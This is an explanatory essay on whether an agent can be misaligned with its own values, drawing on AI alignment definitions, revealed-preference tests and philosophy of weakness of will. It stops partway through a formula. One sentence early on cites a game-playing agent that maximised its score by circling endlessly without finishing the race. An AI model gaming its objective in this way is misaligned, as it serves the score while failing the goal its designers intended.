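# Self-unalignment: whether an agent can be misaligned with its own values

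## What it could mean for an agent to be misaligned with itself

An agent is self-unaligned when it does not relate to itself in the way that would count as alignment between two agents. The idea comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where alignment is normally a relation between a machine and the person or group whose wishes it should serve. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the challenge as ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that humans prefer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when A is trying to do what H wants it to do.

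The obvious worry about that definition is that A might be trying to do something else, but what H wants may also be unclear. Christiano called the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

### What "what H wants" refers to

Even with one person and one AI, "alignment" can mean at least six things. Gabriel (2020) considered them in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* and found a problem with each.

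The AI could follow H's instructions literally. An agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game did roughly this, and it circled indefinitely without finishing the race. The AI could follow the intention behind the instructions, but people's intentions can be misinformed or harmful. It could follow H's revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what H chooses over other available options. Gabriel objects that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and that people choose things that hurt them. It could follow H's informed preferences, the ones H would have if rational and aware of the facts. This removes some of those errors, but a well-informed person can still want something self-destructive. It could serve H's interests, meaning what is objectively good for H, but this leaves out what H is morally entitled to (stealing might be in someone's interest).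 Finally, it could follow values, meaning what the AI ought to do according to H or H's society, but then someone has to settle which values to use and who chooses them.

Much of the literature does not distinguish between these. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) remarks that AI researchers often confuse the items on Gabriel's list, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found writers using values, goals and preferences interchangeably. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, also blurs the distinction. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the technique treats a judgement the same way whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

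More precise vocabulary doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because some of it lies in H. Even if a designer settles on preferences, H may have several that conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts a person's preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values). It holds that people act under all of them at once and concludes that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

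### Whether the relation holds between a system and itself

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) turned this into a question about the alignment relation, meaning whatever must hold between A and H for A to count as aligned with H. They draw the relation as an arrow, f, and note that different proposals give it different meanings, usually without saying so. If alignment is a relation, the same system can be at both ends of the arrow.

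A relation is reflexive when everything bears it to itself. "Is the same age as" is reflexive. "Is older than" never holds between a thing and itself. "Trusts" is messier, because some people trust themselves and some don't. Kulveit and Hadshar asked whether the alignment relation is reflexive, and their answer was that on most existing ways of spelling it out, either a human being clearly fails to be self-aligned or nobody can tell. (Their complaint that alignment proposals mostly pass over this is a separate matter.)

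If we put H in both places in Christiano's definition, H is aligned with H when H is trying to do what H wants H to do. Here "H" refers both to whatever produces the behaviour and to whatever the behaviour ought to answer to, so H trivially meets the condition only if those are the same thing. A single person in whom they differ would show that an agent is not always aligned with itself.

To show how they could come apart, Kulveit and Hadshar give H some insides. Their toy model has three ingredients:

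- a set of parts, p₁ to pₙ, with different goals, motivations or preferences;
- a world model, which is a body of beliefs about how things are and what each action would lead to, and which all the parts share;
- an aggregation procedure, Σ, which turns what the parts want, given the world model, into one action.

The world model predicts where each available action leads, each part evaluates the predictions according to its own goal or preferences, and Σ takes the evaluations and outputs an action. A part is only a component that one can usefully describe as having a goal or preferences. Kulveit and Hadshar say that representing a part as an agent only sometimes helps, and they offer the whole model as an illustration. Whether people really contain such parts is contested.

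In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit applied the picture to himself. He listed among his desires reducing the risks from advanced AI, drinking good tea and spending time with his partner. One of these could take over and suppress the others, a dictatorship that he thinks is typically not great for humans. Or they could be arranged so that each does better by being part of him. He also said he would like a theory that covers cases in which people sabotage themselves.

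In the toy model, "what system H wants" could mean the output of Σ, the aggregation procedure H actually uses. It could also mean what H's individual parts want, or what a Pareto-optimal aggregation procedure would output, though H may not use such a procedure.

### Work, rest or the phone

A person gets home at eight in the evening with a grant application to finish. They can work on it, rest properly, or scroll on their phone. The person has two parts, a career part and a comfort part, which value the options as follows.

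| Option | Career part | Comfort part |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 |
| Rest | 4 | 8 |
| Scroll | 1 | 3 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which somebody ranks one thing above another. A set of preferences orders the options from best to worst if it is complete (for any two options, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if work is at least as good as rest, and rest at least as good as scrolling, then work is at least as good as scrolling). Both parts have such an ordering. The career part's is work, rest, scrolling, and the comfort part's is rest, scrolling, work.

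The numbers are utilities. A utility function assigns larger numbers to higher-ranked options and, in modern usage, does not measure pleasure. If only the order mattered, the career part's 10, 4 and 1 could just as well be 3, 2 and 1. Decision theorists use gambles to give the gaps meaning. The career part values rest at 4, a third of the way from scrolling (1) to work (10), so it is indifferent between resting for certain and a lottery with a 1/3 chance of working and a 2/3 chance of scrolling. The comfort part is indifferent between scrolling for certain and a lottery with a 3/8 chance of resting and a 5/8 chance of working.

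The numbers can't be compared between the parts. Gambles fix each part's scale only up to a choice of zero and unit, so we can't say that the career part's 10 for work is more than the comfort part's 8 for rest. If we add the numbers as they are, rest has the highest total, with 12 against 10 for work and 4 for scrolling. Doubling the career part's numbers doesn't change what that part prefers, but it makes work win by 20 to 16. Anyone who wants to decide the evening by adding the numbers first has to justify a way of converting between the two scales.

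In this person, Σ lets each part block the other's favourite option. Guilt about the application spoils any attempt to lie down, and tiredness stops any attempt to open the application. Picking up the phone is too small a commitment to trigger either reaction, so the person scrolls instead.

If work is unavailable (say the funder's website is down until morning), the person rests, because both parts prefer rest to scrolling and neither blocks it. So removing an option that the person was not going to take changes what the person does. Σ is better thought of here as a habit than as a clever bargaining move, because when all three options are available, the career part gets 1 from the stand-off and would get 4 by letting the person rest. Σ is also not a complete account of how anyone decides, since on an evening that offered only work and one alternative, the two blocks would rule out both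 options.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one part better off and none worse off. Switching from scrolling to rest is a Pareto improvement because the career part goes from 1 to 4 and the comfort part from 3 to 8. Switching from scrolling to work is not, because the comfort part drops from 3 to 0. An option is Pareto-optimal when no available option is a Pareto improvement on it, so work and rest are Pareto-optimal here but scrolling isn't. An aggregation procedure is Pareto-optimal when it selects only Pareto-optimal options.

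That standard is weaker than it sounds. It doesn't settle whether to work or rest, and a person whose career part always got its way would meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that using it as the only criterion amounts to treating every conflict as a tie, so that a small loss on one side can cancel a large gain on the other. Stronger standards have a different problem. The same entry reports a 1986 proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining several partial orderings into one overall ordering can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also give a complete and transitive result. A person may therefore lack a coherent overall ordering even if each part has one.

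"What this person wants" that evening differs under each of Kulveit and Hadshar's three readings. Under the first, it is the output of Σ, which is scrolling. Under the second, it is what the parts want, which is work for one and rest for the other. Under the third, it is what a Pareto-optimal procedure would deliver, which could be work or rest but never scrolling.

### Conditions that resemble self-unalignment

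People often waste an evening without being misaligned with themselves. Someone who rests tonight because they think the deadline is Friday, when it is tomorrow morning, has made a mistake about the world and may have no inner conflict. Christiano's definition of alignment between two agents allows for such mistakes. If A thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges, Christiano still calls A aligned, because his definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or ability. The toy model also separates factual mistakes from misalignment, by having all the parts share one world model so that they disagree only about what to pursue.

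A slip is a failure of ability. Someone who means to open an application but taps the wrong icon has not acted on a competing desire, and will go back and tap the right one.

Change over time is harder to separate from self-misalignment. A person who lived for work at thirty and for leisure at sixty may have been wholehearted at both ages, and an agent with only one part could change in the same way, so change is at least distinct from inner conflict. Kanwal and Tran treat the two separately. They define inner coherence as the degree to which the layers of a person's preferences support one another at a given time, and reflective endorsement as whether the person, judging by the preferences they have at the end, would approve of the course they took. However, in a comment on Kulveit and Hadshar's post, Micah Carroll, who works on preferences that shift under an AI's influence, counted changing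 preferences among the ways humans are not self-aligned. That usage is defensible, but it gives two problems the same name, and solving one might not help with the other.

Another possible meaning is disagreement between people. Kulveit and Hadshar say that humans lack self-alignment both individually and collectively, and their toy model fits a committee as well as a person, but one reader replied that these are two different misalignments. The comparison between a divided person and a divided state goes back to Plato, and the same formal tools apply to both. But the comparison assumes that the parts of a person exist and have preferences of their own, which is disputed, while nobody doubts this about the members of a committee.

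None of the four applies to the evening with the phone. The person knows when the deadline is and what two hours of scrolling are like. Their thumb moves as they intend. It all happens in a single evening, and they are alone in the flat.

When asked to stop and think about it, the person ranks rest first, work second and scrolling last, even though they are scrolling at the time. This ranking reflects their endorsed values, the ones they stand by when they reflect, and it differs from both parts' rankings.

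This person may be misaligned with themselves, because they are doing what they rank last, and both of their parts would have preferred another available option. But nobody forced them, and they could have rested at any point in the evening. Anyone who says they really wanted to rest therefore has to explain what that want consisted in.

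## The view that an agent's values are whatever it pursues

One reply is that the person did not want to rest. They were free to rest and scrolled instead, so they valued scrolling most at that moment, and they are either mistaken or being polite when they say they wanted to rest. If an agent's values are whatever it pursues, then self-unalignment is either impossible or just a name for errors.

### Socrates and Hare on knowingly choosing the worse

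Socrates takes this position in Plato's *Protagoras*. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes, he claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to them will continue on a worse one. Most people think we knowingly take the worse course all the time, because pleasure overcomes us. Socrates answers them from a premise they accept, that pleasure makes things good and pain makes them bad. On that premise, people who do something bad because pleasure overcame them have chosen less good because good overcame them. This is hard to make sense of if they could see how much good each course offered, so they must have misjudged the amounts. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than distant ones, and these people lacked the skill to measure them correctly.

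The person with the phone would then be overrating two hours of scrolling because the first video is seconds away. The example assumes they know what that is like, but a follower of Socrates can say that nobody who really knew would scroll for that long.

The premise is a more serious weakness, because it requires that everything good be measurable on a single scale. If finishing an application and being rested are good in different ways that can't be compared on one scale, a person can give up something they care about without having miscalculated. It is also unclear whether Socrates accepted the premise. Josh Wilburn reads it as a view held by ordinary people and by Protagoras, the sophist Socrates is arguing with in the dialogue.

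The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion in 1952 without a theory of pleasure. He started from the idea that the function of "ought" judgements is to guide conduct. To do that, a judgement has to answer the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thought that only a command to oneself, such as "Let me rest", could answer it. So anyone who sincerely accepts "I ought to rest" also accepts the command. Accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out when the time comes, if one is able to. It follows that if someone could rest now but doesn't, they never really judged that they ought to.

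Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some people are psychologically unable to do otherwise, like Medea, whom he thought helpless against her own emotions. Others say "ought" in inverted commas, meaning only that respectable opinion favours the thing. Both kinds of people exist, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described helping himself to two segments of an ice-cream dessert that had one segment for each diner. He gave in to temptation calmly, without losing control of himself.

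Neither explanation fits the evening with the phone very well. The person could have rested at any point, so their case differs from Medea's. They also put the phone away when the funder's website goes down, which someone only paying lip service to rest would have no reason to do.

Hare's argument is still hard to dismiss because the alternative also looks implausible. If judging something best had no special connection with doing it, then doing what one thinks worst would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest and picking up another. People do find it odder, and a theory of values should explain why.

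### Values as the best fit to conduct

Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which he began developing in 1938, let economists avoid asking whether anyone's judgement is sincere. On this theory, a consumer prefers what they buy to what they could have bought instead.

On a looser version of this view, common in the philosophy of mind, an agent has whatever beliefs and values make the best overall sense of its conduct. An interpreter can treat a tap on the wrong icon as a slip, or explain an early night by a mistaken belief about a deadline. But on this view, there is no further fact about what the agent really values beyond the best interpretation.

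This has real attractions. Hidden wants are cheap, and anybody can claim that deep down they want to write a novel. Someone who has had free evenings for ten years and hasn't written a page has given us good reason to doubt it. (Gabriel's objection that many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour still stands.)

On this view, the alignment relation is reflexive, meaning that every agent is aligned with itself. Kulveit and Hadshar describe one approach to alignment as working "at the boundary" of H, where A serves whatever comes out of H's aggregation procedure. If H takes the place of A, the condition is that H's output matches itself. Every agent meets it, including a person who scrolls until two in the morning and a thermostat. Self-alignment is then guaranteed but uninformative, because nothing an agent did could count against it.

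A defender can accept this and still ask whether all of an agent's choices could have come from the same values. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes the standard criterion of rationality in economics as maximising a utility function that is stable across many observed choices. Any single choice meets this criterion trivially, so an agent can violate it only over two or more choices.

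### Testing for a single ordering

Suppose we observe a consumer on several days. On day k the prices are pₖ and the consumer buys the bundle xₖ. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use these definitions:

- **Revealed preference:** xₖ is revealed preferred to xₗ if pₖ·xₖ ≥ pₖ·xₗ, so that the consumer could have afforded xₗ when they bought xₖ. The preference is strict if xₗ would have cost less.
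- **The weak axiom (WARP):** if xₖ is revealed preferred to xₗ, then xₗ is not strictly revealed preferred to xₖ.
- **The generalised axiom (GARP):** no chain of bundles exists in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first.

The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some continuous utility function that always increases with consumption would make each purchase the best one affordable. Polisson and Quah (2024) give a proof in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. So if the purchases break the axiom, no single utility function of that kind can account for all of them.

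Here is a consumer who breaks it. There are two goods, and (4, 2) means four units of one and two of the other.

| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Consumer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Each time, the consumer spends 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates the weak axiom and therefore the generalised axiom.

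Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly a consumer's choices violate the generalised axiom. For a number e between 0 and 1, xₖ counts as revealed preferred to xₗ only if e(pₖ·xₖ) ≥ pₖ·xₗ, as if the consumer had a smaller budget. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the axiom holds. In the example, the reduced budget at e = 0.8 is 8, which is what the other bundle costs, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. It returns for any e above 0.8. The index is therefore 0.8, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

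The money pump index is the share of the consumer's spending that a cunning trader could extract. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at prices (1, 2) and sells it to the consumer for 10 at prices (2, 1). Then the trader does the same with (2, 4) in the other direction. The profit is 4 on total spending of 20:

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (2 + 2) / 20 = 0.2

The two indices add up to 1 here only because the example is symmetrical. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) describes a consumer who spends 1 on each of two days, when the bundle they didn't choose would have cost 0.5 on one day and 0.8 on the other. Afriat's index is again 0.8, because weakening one of the two preferences is enough to break the cycle. The money pump index includes both gaps and is 0.35. In longer cycles the two indices can disagree completely. Echenique and colleagues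 construct an example with three purchases in which Afriat's index is 1, although a trader could extract nearly everything the consumer spends.

On Polisson and Quah's reading, a consumer with an index of 0.8 could have reached the same utility for about 20% less on at least one purchase, whichever well-behaved utility function we attribute to them. For some such function, the consumer could not have saved materially more than that on any purchase. Echenique found that most empirical papers make the looser claim that this consumer wastes 20% of their money. He objects that waste has to be relative to some goal, and that it is unclear what the goal would be, because no utility function fits these choices.

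### Whether the indices measure a divided agent

The consumer in the table spends 80% of the money on the first good one day and 80% on the second good the other day. Two selves with fixed and opposite spending habits, taking turns to shop, would make exactly these purchases. So the indices might seem to measure how divided someone is. Echenique and colleagues argue for something close to this. They consider a consumer who switches between two utility functions, and argue that, for a given direction of price change, the money pump is bigger when the purchases under the two functions differ more.

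Echenique's later paper undermines that reading. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each contain a Dr Jekyll and a Mr Hyde with different tastes. Alice's Hyde shops in nine periods out of ten, while Bob's two selves alternate. Bob seems much less stable, but both score 0.8 on Afriat's index. In another example, with four goods, making the two selves less alike can raise the score, so the more divided agent looks more consistent. If we put numbers into his formula, increasing the distance between their spending shares from 1 to 1.28 raises the index from 0.42 to 0.48. Echenique says the problem also affects the money pump index.

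People do depart from a single ordering, though usually not by much. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports an online experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts along a randomly drawn budget line, knowing that a coin flip would decide which account paid out. The computer then picked one round and paid 25 cents per point.

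Participants with more income or education scored higher on Afriat's index, as did younger people. Households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, after the researchers adjusted for income, education, occupation and family structure. This is a correlation, but it changed little when they added further controls. They take it as evidence that consistency reflects a general ability to make decisions.

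That is different from inner harmony. Choi and colleagues list reasons why someone might break the generalised axiom, including slips, rules of thumb and how a problem is framed. Another is that a person's preferences may depend on something that changes between rounds and that the experimenter can't see.

Echenique, Lee and Shum studied two years of supermarket data, from 1991 to 1993, on 494 households in an American city, and grouped the food purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 broke the generalised axiom at least once, but the typical money pump was about 6% of spending, or $12.80 in an average month's food budget of $213. The researchers couldn't rule out that errors in the recorded prices, mostly from coupons, explained every violation. Their test favours that explanation, but they had to assume errors a fifth as large before it rejected the explanation in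 even 5% of cases.

They also used ice cream to test whether seasonal changes in taste were responsible. The money pump was 1.52% between summer and winter and 2.16% between winter and spring, whereas the summer-winter figure should have been larger if seasonal tastes were the cause.

When they simulated households with no preferences, which spent their budgets at random, only three or four in 494 broke the generalised axiom. Real households broke it about a hundred times as often. With budgets like these, satisfying the axiom is poor evidence that someone has a single stable preference ordering.

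The scores also may not capture anything lasting about a person. *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* compares participants' scores on two sets of choices and reports a correlation of −0.033 for Afriat's index and 0.023 for the money pump index. Afriat's index depends only on the worst violation, so one careless choice can ruin a score. Two measures that are less sensitive to outliers had higher correlations, 0.303 and 0.353, but these are still low, so one person's score on one occasion doesn't tell us much. A score that was pure noise would be unlikely to predict household wealth, though, so reliability probably varies a lot between tasks.

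### The evening with the phone

The weak axiom also applies where there are no prices. If someone picks x when y is available, they shouldn't pick y on another occasion when x is available. The person with the grant application scrolls when all three options are open, but rests when the application website is down and they can only scroll or rest. They have picked each over the other, and no ordering puts each above the other.

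They might be indifferent between the two and choose on a whim, in which case both choices fit one ordering. But a tiny incentive, such as a euro to rest, should then make them rest every time, and a euro would not relieve this person's guilt over the application.

Afriat's index and the money pump index both require prices. An alternative, which *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* credits to Houtman and Maks, is to find the largest set of choices consistent with a single preference ordering. If the funder's website is down on one evening in ten, an ordering with scrolling on top fits nine of the ten choices, for a score of 0.9. If it is down on five evenings, the score is 0.5. The person is the same in both cases, and the score differs only because the website is down more often.

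Someone who thinks that values are whatever an agent pursues has a good reply to this. Resting when you could be working is a different option from resting when you can't, because only the first comes with guilt. Suppose the person ranks guilt-free rest first, scrolling second and guilty rest third. Then they scroll on the ordinary evening, rest when the website is down, and get the best available option both times.

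Replies of this kind are often correct. A guest who takes a biscuit from a full plate but leaves the last one isn't being inconsistent, because taking the last biscuit is ruder.

It is hard to know where this redescription should stop. If every change in the alternatives creates a new option, nobody faces the same option in two situations, and no two choices can conflict. The consumer in the table could say that (4, 2) at one set of prices is a different option from (4, 2) at another. Echenique makes a parallel point about changing preferences, which will fit any data if they are unstable enough. If a defender allows unlimited redescription, every possible agent counts as perfectly consistent, so the defender can't be refuted but also can't measure anything.

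So a redescription ought to pick out something the person cares about and have consequences we can check. If the one about guilt is right, the person should rest once a colleague convinces them that the application can safely wait, even though they could still work. They should also be willing to say, on an ordinary evening, that scrolling is better than resting with the application unfinished.

When this person stops to think, with the application still open, they say the opposite and rank rest above scrolling. A strict behaviourist can dismiss that as mere talk. But if the toy model is right about this person, the guilt is one part's resistance to what the other part wants. Including that guilt in the description of resting makes the choices fit a single ordering but does not remove the conflict. Under the ordinary description of the options, the person violates the weak axiom, and the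 redescription avoids this only by treating the effects of the conflict as a feature of rest.

### Davidson on acting against one's better judgement

Consistency tests would miss a worse case. Someone who scrolls every evening, whatever the alternatives, satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference, even if they think every time that they should be resting. To find anything wrong with this person, we have to allow that people can judge one thing better and freely do another.

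Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that they can. On his definition, someone acts incontinently when they do b intentionally, believe that they could do a instead, and judge that a would be better, all things considered. He was certain that this happens. It seems impossible because of two principles that he also found plausible:

- **P1:** If someone wants to do a more than b, and believes they are free to do either, then they will do a if they do either intentionally.
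- **P2:** If someone judges that it would be better to do a than b, then they want to do a more than b.

Together these two principles imply that nobody who thinks they have the choice intentionally does b while judging a to be better. Davidson kept both principles and looked more closely at the judgement. When we deliberate, we make judgements relative to particular reasons. For example, I might judge that resting is better given how tired I am, and that working is better given the deadline. Neither judgement commits me to a conclusion. Davidson argued that even a judgement in light of *all* my reasons is still relative to those reasons. Similarly, a detective can observe that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it.

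P2 is about the unconditional conclusion that a is better. So the person with the phone can judge that everything they have considered favours rest, fail to conclude that rest is better, and scroll without violating P1 or P2. They haven't contradicted themselves, but they have broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, which requires us to do what we judge best on all the available relevant reasons. They have a reason to scroll, but by their own judgment it isn't sufficient, so they can't fully make sense of what they are doing.

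Many philosophers think this doesn't go far enough. Michael Bratman's character Sam is deep into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend assumes he decided that drinking was best, but Sam denies it: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Unlike a detective who is still weighing the evidence, Sam has reached his conclusion and is acting against it, which P1 and P2 rule out. Davidson has to say that Sam never really concluded that abstaining was better, which is very close to what Hare would have said.

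Alfred Mele rejects the tight link between judging and wanting. He thinks that how strongly a person wants something can be out of proportion to how highly they rate it, and that people often want rewards close at hand more than they think those rewards deserve. Socrates also blamed nearness, but he thought it distorted people's judgement, whereas Mele thinks it can move someone whose judgement is sound. Mele's view fits Sam and the person with the phone. But if a want can move Sam whatever he thinks of it, he starts to look like Medea, and it becomes harder to say that he is drinking freely.

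Even if people do act against their better judgement, their judgement may not be the best guide to what they value. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought that she should get a PhD in chemistry. She grows restless and sad during the programme, discounts these feelings whenever she reconsiders, then quits on impulse. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally, because quitting fits more of her beliefs and desires than staying does, and her judgement that she should stay is only one of those beliefs. Quitting may therefore reflect Emily's values better than her judgement does, but she had already spent years working towards the PhD, and anyone who inferred her values from her conduct during that time would have got them wrong.

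## The view that an agent's values are those it endorses on reflection

Arpaly sided with Emily's conduct over her judgement. The more traditional view is that a person's considered judgement determines what they value. On this view, the person with the phone ranked rest first when they stopped to think, so they wanted to rest but scrolled anyway. Self-unalignment is then a gap between the layer of the agent with the authority to settle what it values and whatever moves it to act. Defenders of this view disagree about where that authority comes from.

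### Reason as the ruler of the soul

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates explains inner conflict by dividing the soul into parts, rather than by bad measurement as he did before. He argues from the principle that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object. Some people are thirsty but refuse to drink, so one part of the soul must pull them towards the water while another holds them back. Socrates uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part. Leontius wanted to stare at the corpses of some executed men, but the wish disgusted him. He eventually gave in and ran up to them, cursing his own eyes. Because Leontius was angry at his own appetite, Socrates adds a spirited part, which gets angry and cares about honour, to reason and appetite.

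Plato thinks reason should rule because it is wise and looks after the whole soul, and that the other parts do best under its rule. The second claim is partly true of the evening with the phone. The endorsed ranking puts rest first, and both parts prefer rest to scrolling. But it also puts work above scrolling, so on an evening when rest is impossible, say because the neighbours are drilling, following it would leave the comfort part worse off than scrolling would.

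Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) contrasts Plato's idea of reason with David Hume's. In decision theory, an agent starts with a value for each possible outcome, works out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected value. In Hume's view, the agent uses reason only to work out the likelihoods, while in Plato's, the agent also uses it to set the values. For Plato, reason is therefore itself a source of motivation, and thinking something good already involves wanting it.

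Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model is closer to Hume's view, because only its parts have values. A Platonist would have to add something to the model to represent an endorsed ranking, and a sceptic could reply that the addition is just another part.

### Wanting to want something

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that the authoritative layer consists of desires about other desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as rest. Frankfurt used a person's *will* to mean the desire that moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will, which is narrower than wanting to have that desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients, but not want to act on it.

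Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always takes the drug. Frankfurt thinks this man can truthfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own, because he has identified himself with the desire to refrain. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two first-order desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. A third is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

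If an agent is aligned when its will is the one it wants to have, the unwilling addict is misaligned with himself and the delighted one is aligned. The wanton is neither, even if his desires conflict, because he has no second-order volition for his will to match or violate. So inner conflict isn't enough for self-unalignment on this account.

Like the unwilling addict, the person with the phone fails to act on the desire they want to act on. They want to rest, but they scroll instead. They could have rested, though, whereas the addict is compelled. The gap between the desire a person endorses and the one they act on can therefore exist without compulsion, and a theory of it need not settle whether the person was free.

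Watson objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. If someone's first-order desires conflict, adding a desire about them adds to the conflict and gives none of the desires a special status. Someone could also be a wanton about their second-order desires, not caring which of them prevails. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same problem.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress and argued that a person can end it by identifying *decisively* with a desire. If someone wants without reservation to concentrate on their work, they can properly refuse to ask whether they want to want that. Watson found this arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider higher-order desires. If it means more, he argued, then the commitment is what ends the regress, and people can commit themselves directly to resting without first forming a desire about their desires.

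In later work Frankfurt explained identification as wholeheartedness, which includes being satisfied with a desire. Being satisfied here means having no restless urge to change, which requires no further desire, so the regress stops. However, somebody who has given up on their life might also have no urge to change anything, and it would be odd to conclude that their resignation reflects what they value.

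### Valuing as a separate source of motivation

Watson distinguishes between two systems in an agent, rather than between higher and lower orders of desire. An agent's valuational system is whatever combines with its factual beliefs to produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. Its motivational system is whatever moves it to act. The two overlap a good deal, but an agent can be motivated to do something it doesn't value. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, even though he gives this no value at all, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

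Watson identifies a person's values with the aims and principles they would say, in a calm moment and without deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. He also requires values to have considerable influence on action, which partly addresses the revealed-preference theorist's complaint that people can profess values insincerely. If someone never feels inclined to act on a supposed value, even in the right circumstances, that counts against their having it, as with a would-be novelist who never feels inclined to write.

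He also answers his own question about authority, by arguing that the valuational system has its special status because it is the standpoint from which the person judges. We can disown a particular aim only from the standpoint of other aims that we keep. If we stepped back from all of them at once, we would have no point of view from which to judge anything.

That answer doesn't guarantee that the person has only one standpoint. Watson accepts that there may be conflicts nobody can resolve, and he is inclined to think that someone with a severe enough split has no standpoint. He also points out that a strong desire can influence what a person calls worthwhile for as long as the desire lasts, which makes their values harder to identify. For example, a person might give a different ranking if asked halfway through a funny video.

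Guilt is hard to place for a similar reason. Watson thinks it can be left over from a person's upbringing, even though it sounds like a value judgement. Someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when they no longer see any reason to stay married. The guilt that stops the person from resting may be like this, since they rank rest above work when they think about it. If so, their career part has been blocking rest with a feeling they don't endorse.

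*It's Easy Being Free* points out that an agent can close a gap between what it endorses and what it does by revising the second-order volition instead of the behaviour. It suggests that this may even be the most rational course, because second-order volitions are arguably more responsive to reasons, and it cites evidence that people readily change their conception of themselves when their desires conflict. The person could decide that they are someone who likes videos and that there is nothing wrong with that, which would close the gap without changing how they spend their evenings.

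A follower of Watson can reply that it matters why the person changed their mind. If they noticed that the videos do cheer them up, they have learned something about what is good for them. If they only wanted to stop feeling bad, a desire has biased their judgement. It can be hard for anyone, including the person, to tell which of these happened.

### Making oneself into an agent

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian who also draws on the *Republic*, thinks much of the trouble comes from picturing reason and desire as opponents. In this picture, which she calls the combat model, the two fight and the winner determines what the person does. She objects that this leaves the person out. If a craving wins, something inside the person has produced a movement, but it is unclear why that movement counts as the person's action.

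She prefers to compare the soul to a city with a constitution. Appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit carries out the decision. A city can go to war even if some citizens voted against it, because the decision went through the procedure that makes them one city. In the same way, reason's decision counts as the person's because deciding through the soul's constitution turns a collection of impulses into somebody who can act, whether or not reason is the strongest or highest of the desires.

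Korsgaard describes a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then sees a book in a shop window and goes inside to look for it. Before he finds it, he meets a friend who persuades him to come for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking anything, and by then he is in too much pain to study. Each step made some sense when he took it, but he did none of the things he set out to do except take a short walk. The person with the phone similarly got neither part's first choice.

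On this account, people achieve alignment with themselves to varying degrees. One worry is that bad actions then hardly count as actions, so the person with the phone could say that *they* never really scrolled. Korsgaard can answer that a badly governed person is still responsible for what they do, just as a badly governed city is still responsible for its wars. Plato's tyrannical man is a harder case. A single obsessive desire organises his whole life, and he looks more unified than most people. Korsgaard has to say that he isn't really unified, because the obsession doesn't govern for the good of the whole person. That may be right, but it relies on an idea of what is good for him that the idea of unity alone doesn't provide.

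### Measuring disagreement between the layers

Unlike these philosophers, Kanwal and Tran offer a way to calculate how far apart a person's layers are, in a constraint they call inner coherence. They intend it for AI systems that influence what people want. They don't name any layer as authoritative, but they suggest that a system might help people make their practical choices fit the broader commitments those choices are meant to serve.

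The constraint needs a measure of how much the layers of a person's preferences disagree at time t, written D_t. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later conflict count for less, the total over a period is

J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T

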